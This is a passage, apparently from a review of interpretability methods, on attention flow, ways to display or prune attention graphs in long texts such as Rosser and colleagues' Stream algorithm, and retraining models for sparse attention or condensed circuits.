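Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each connection as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the prediction. A path can carry only as much as its weakest connection, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, the three paths from "Cats" can carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. "Often" can supply 0.4 and "drink" 0.6. This ranks "Cats" above "often", although rollout put it slightly below.

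*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) extends this idea. It adds a single source and a single destination to the graph, finds the largest total flow between them, and scores each input token by the flow that passes through it. The graph has one node per token at every level, plus the source and destination, so 100 tokens and 12 layers require 1,302 nodes.

Different flows can reach the same maximum. In the example, the total is always 1, but the share that passes through "Cats" can range from 0.1 to 0.5. *RIFT* notes that the newer method also uses gradients and a barrier method, an optimisation technique that can select one of these flows. Like rollout, the newer method produces one score per token, so a reader who wants to see the route has to go back to the graph.

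### Showing less at a time

Matrices worked better for dense graphs in the readability experiments, but a matrix for a long text has too many cells to display. At 10,000 tokens, the matrix for one attention head has 100 million cells, about 50 times the number of pixels on an ordinary screen.

A tool can shrink the matrix by dividing the text into blocks. With blocks of 32 tokens, roughly a sentence each, the grid for the same head has 313 by 313 cells. Rosser and colleagues draw such grids, with each cell showing an average. Because each cell covers 1,024 attention weights, a reader can't distinguish one strong connection from a thousand weak ones. A single weight of 0.5 among zeros averages about 0.0005, about the same as a block in which every weight is 0.0005. Showing each block's maximum instead would preserve the strong connection but hide the weak ones.

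Another option is to draw only a few layers at a time. With the heads merged, three layers of GPT-2 small still have 15,150 attention connections at 100 tokens, which is too many for one picture. A path from layer 2 to layer 11 also does not fit in a three-layer view, so the reader has to remember where the path left one view and find it again in the next.

Interactive tools start with a small picture and add detail when the reader asks for it. The LM Transparency Tool does this with an adjustable threshold. In Ameisen and colleagues' interface, clicking a node shows its connections and examples of text that activate the feature. The reader can then pin useful nodes and combine them into supernodes. Readers can reach any part of the pruned graph, but they see only the details they think to look for, so two people exploring the same graph may end up with different diagrams.

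### Finding the strongest blocks without computing the rest

For each block of the text, Rosser and colleagues' algorithm, Stream, searches for the $k$ earlier blocks that attract the most attention:

1. Divide the earlier text into $k$ equal stretches.
2. Cut each stretch in half, which gives $2k$ halves.
3. Score each half, using the first block in it as a sample.
4. Keep the best $k$ halves and repeat until each one is a single block.

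In a text of 131,072 tokens, the last block has about 4,096 candidate blocks. With $k = 4$, the search needs ten rounds of eight scores, or 80 in all. The total time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text (in proportion to $T \log T$), and the memory grows in proportion to the length. The search saves time by scoring only a sample in step 3, so it can discard an important block in the first round if that block is in the middle of a half whose first block looks irrelevant.

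To choose $k$, Rosser and colleagues run the model with only the selected blocks and look for the smallest $k$ that leaves the next two output tokens unchanged. On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, they could discard 97–99% of the attention connections in a small DeepSeek model. They also asked Gemma 3 1B to retrieve a sentence hidden in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. There they could discard 90–96% of the connections, and the ones leading to the hidden sentence remained visible.

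At 20,000 tokens, one head has about 200 million connections, so keeping 4% of them still leaves 8 million. Rosser and colleagues therefore draw blocks instead of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, they compared a run with $k = 6$, in which the model found the sentence, with a run with $k = 3$, in which it failed, and drew only the connections that appeared in the first run but not the second. Information from the sentence appeared to take two routes to the output, one through a pair of blocks just past the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. The resulting graph is much clearer, but it leaves out every connection that both runs shared, and retrieval may depend on those too.

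Stream also has a positional bias. Models are usually worst at retrieving a sentence from the middle of a long text, but with Stream retrieval became weaker towards the end, with failures in texts of more than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to using the same $k$ everywhere. With $k = 10$, a position with 20 earlier blocks keeps half of them, while a position with 300 keeps about 3%. They suggest letting $k$ vary.

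They make no causal claims for the method, which also ignores the feed-forward blocks and the carry-over connections. Checking that two tokens stay unchanged is a modest test, although in their experiments a model that passed it usually reproduced the rest of its output too. Different heads seemed to pick out important reasoning steps at different text lengths.

### Training the model to use fewer connections

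If a model spreads its computation over millions of connections, a small graph of that computation will always leave something out, so some researchers have retrained models to use fewer connections.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give every attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. They train the model further with a penalty on open gates, which automatically weakens if the model's predictions become worse than a set target. A closed gate sets its connection to exactly zero, so a graph can omit that connection without losing anything.

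Only 0.22% of the attention connections stayed open in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. The targets allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to rise by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

GPT-2's gates were trained on 64-token texts. At that length, the model has about 300,000 attention connections, and 0.22% of them is roughly 660, few enough for a reader to explore in a drawing. But OLMo's gates were trained on texts of only 512 tokens, so neither result shows how many connections a model would need for a long document. If the share stayed at 0.22%, GPT-2 would still have about 160,000 open connections at 1,000 tokens.

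Explanations of particular tasks also became smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copied a string of letters, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, they needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. In the attribution graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original, which made it practical to work out why each head attended where it did.

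Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, concentrates one behaviour at a time. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with positions merged, so the graph does not grow with the text. GPT-2 starts with 2,041 connections and the largest model tested, Qwen3-4B, with 43,993. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the connections and cut the weakest, starting with 30% of them. A cut connection carries values from a contrasting prompt.
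2. Train a small set of added weights so that the reduced model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the main comparison method found in the unchanged model at similar accuracy. On average it was about 8 times smaller. Final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections. Repeating the search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. These changes raised perplexity by a median of 9% on text not used in the process.

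The small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of the connections in 19 of them and found that every connection was necessary in 11, while the other eight had some that could be removed.

Weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same principle to the model's weights. Training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

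The main objection to all these methods is that the altered model may compute its answer differently from the original. If the original used 61 heads to copy the letters, a diagram of 9 heads in the altered model doesn't explain how the original did it. As with replacement models, matching outputs can't show whether the two models work the same way.

Circuit condensation provides some evidence on both sides. The condensed models chose the same answer as the originals on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The connections they kept also ranked highly in the original models, and the small circuits predicted the originals' mistakes better than circuits of the same size from the original models. When GPT-2 was tested on completing sentences about Mary and John, 17 of the 24 remaining heads were among the 26 with a known role.

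But condensation removed three of the eight backup heads, which are part of how the original model works. Changing the signal that steers attention away from the wrong name also flipped the answer 93% of the time in the condensed circuit but only about 65% of the time in the original. The condensed circuit follows the published explanation more closely than the model that the explanation was written for. Senthil Kumar describes the circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. A researcher can use such a circuit to form a hypothesis about the original model, but still has to test it on that model.
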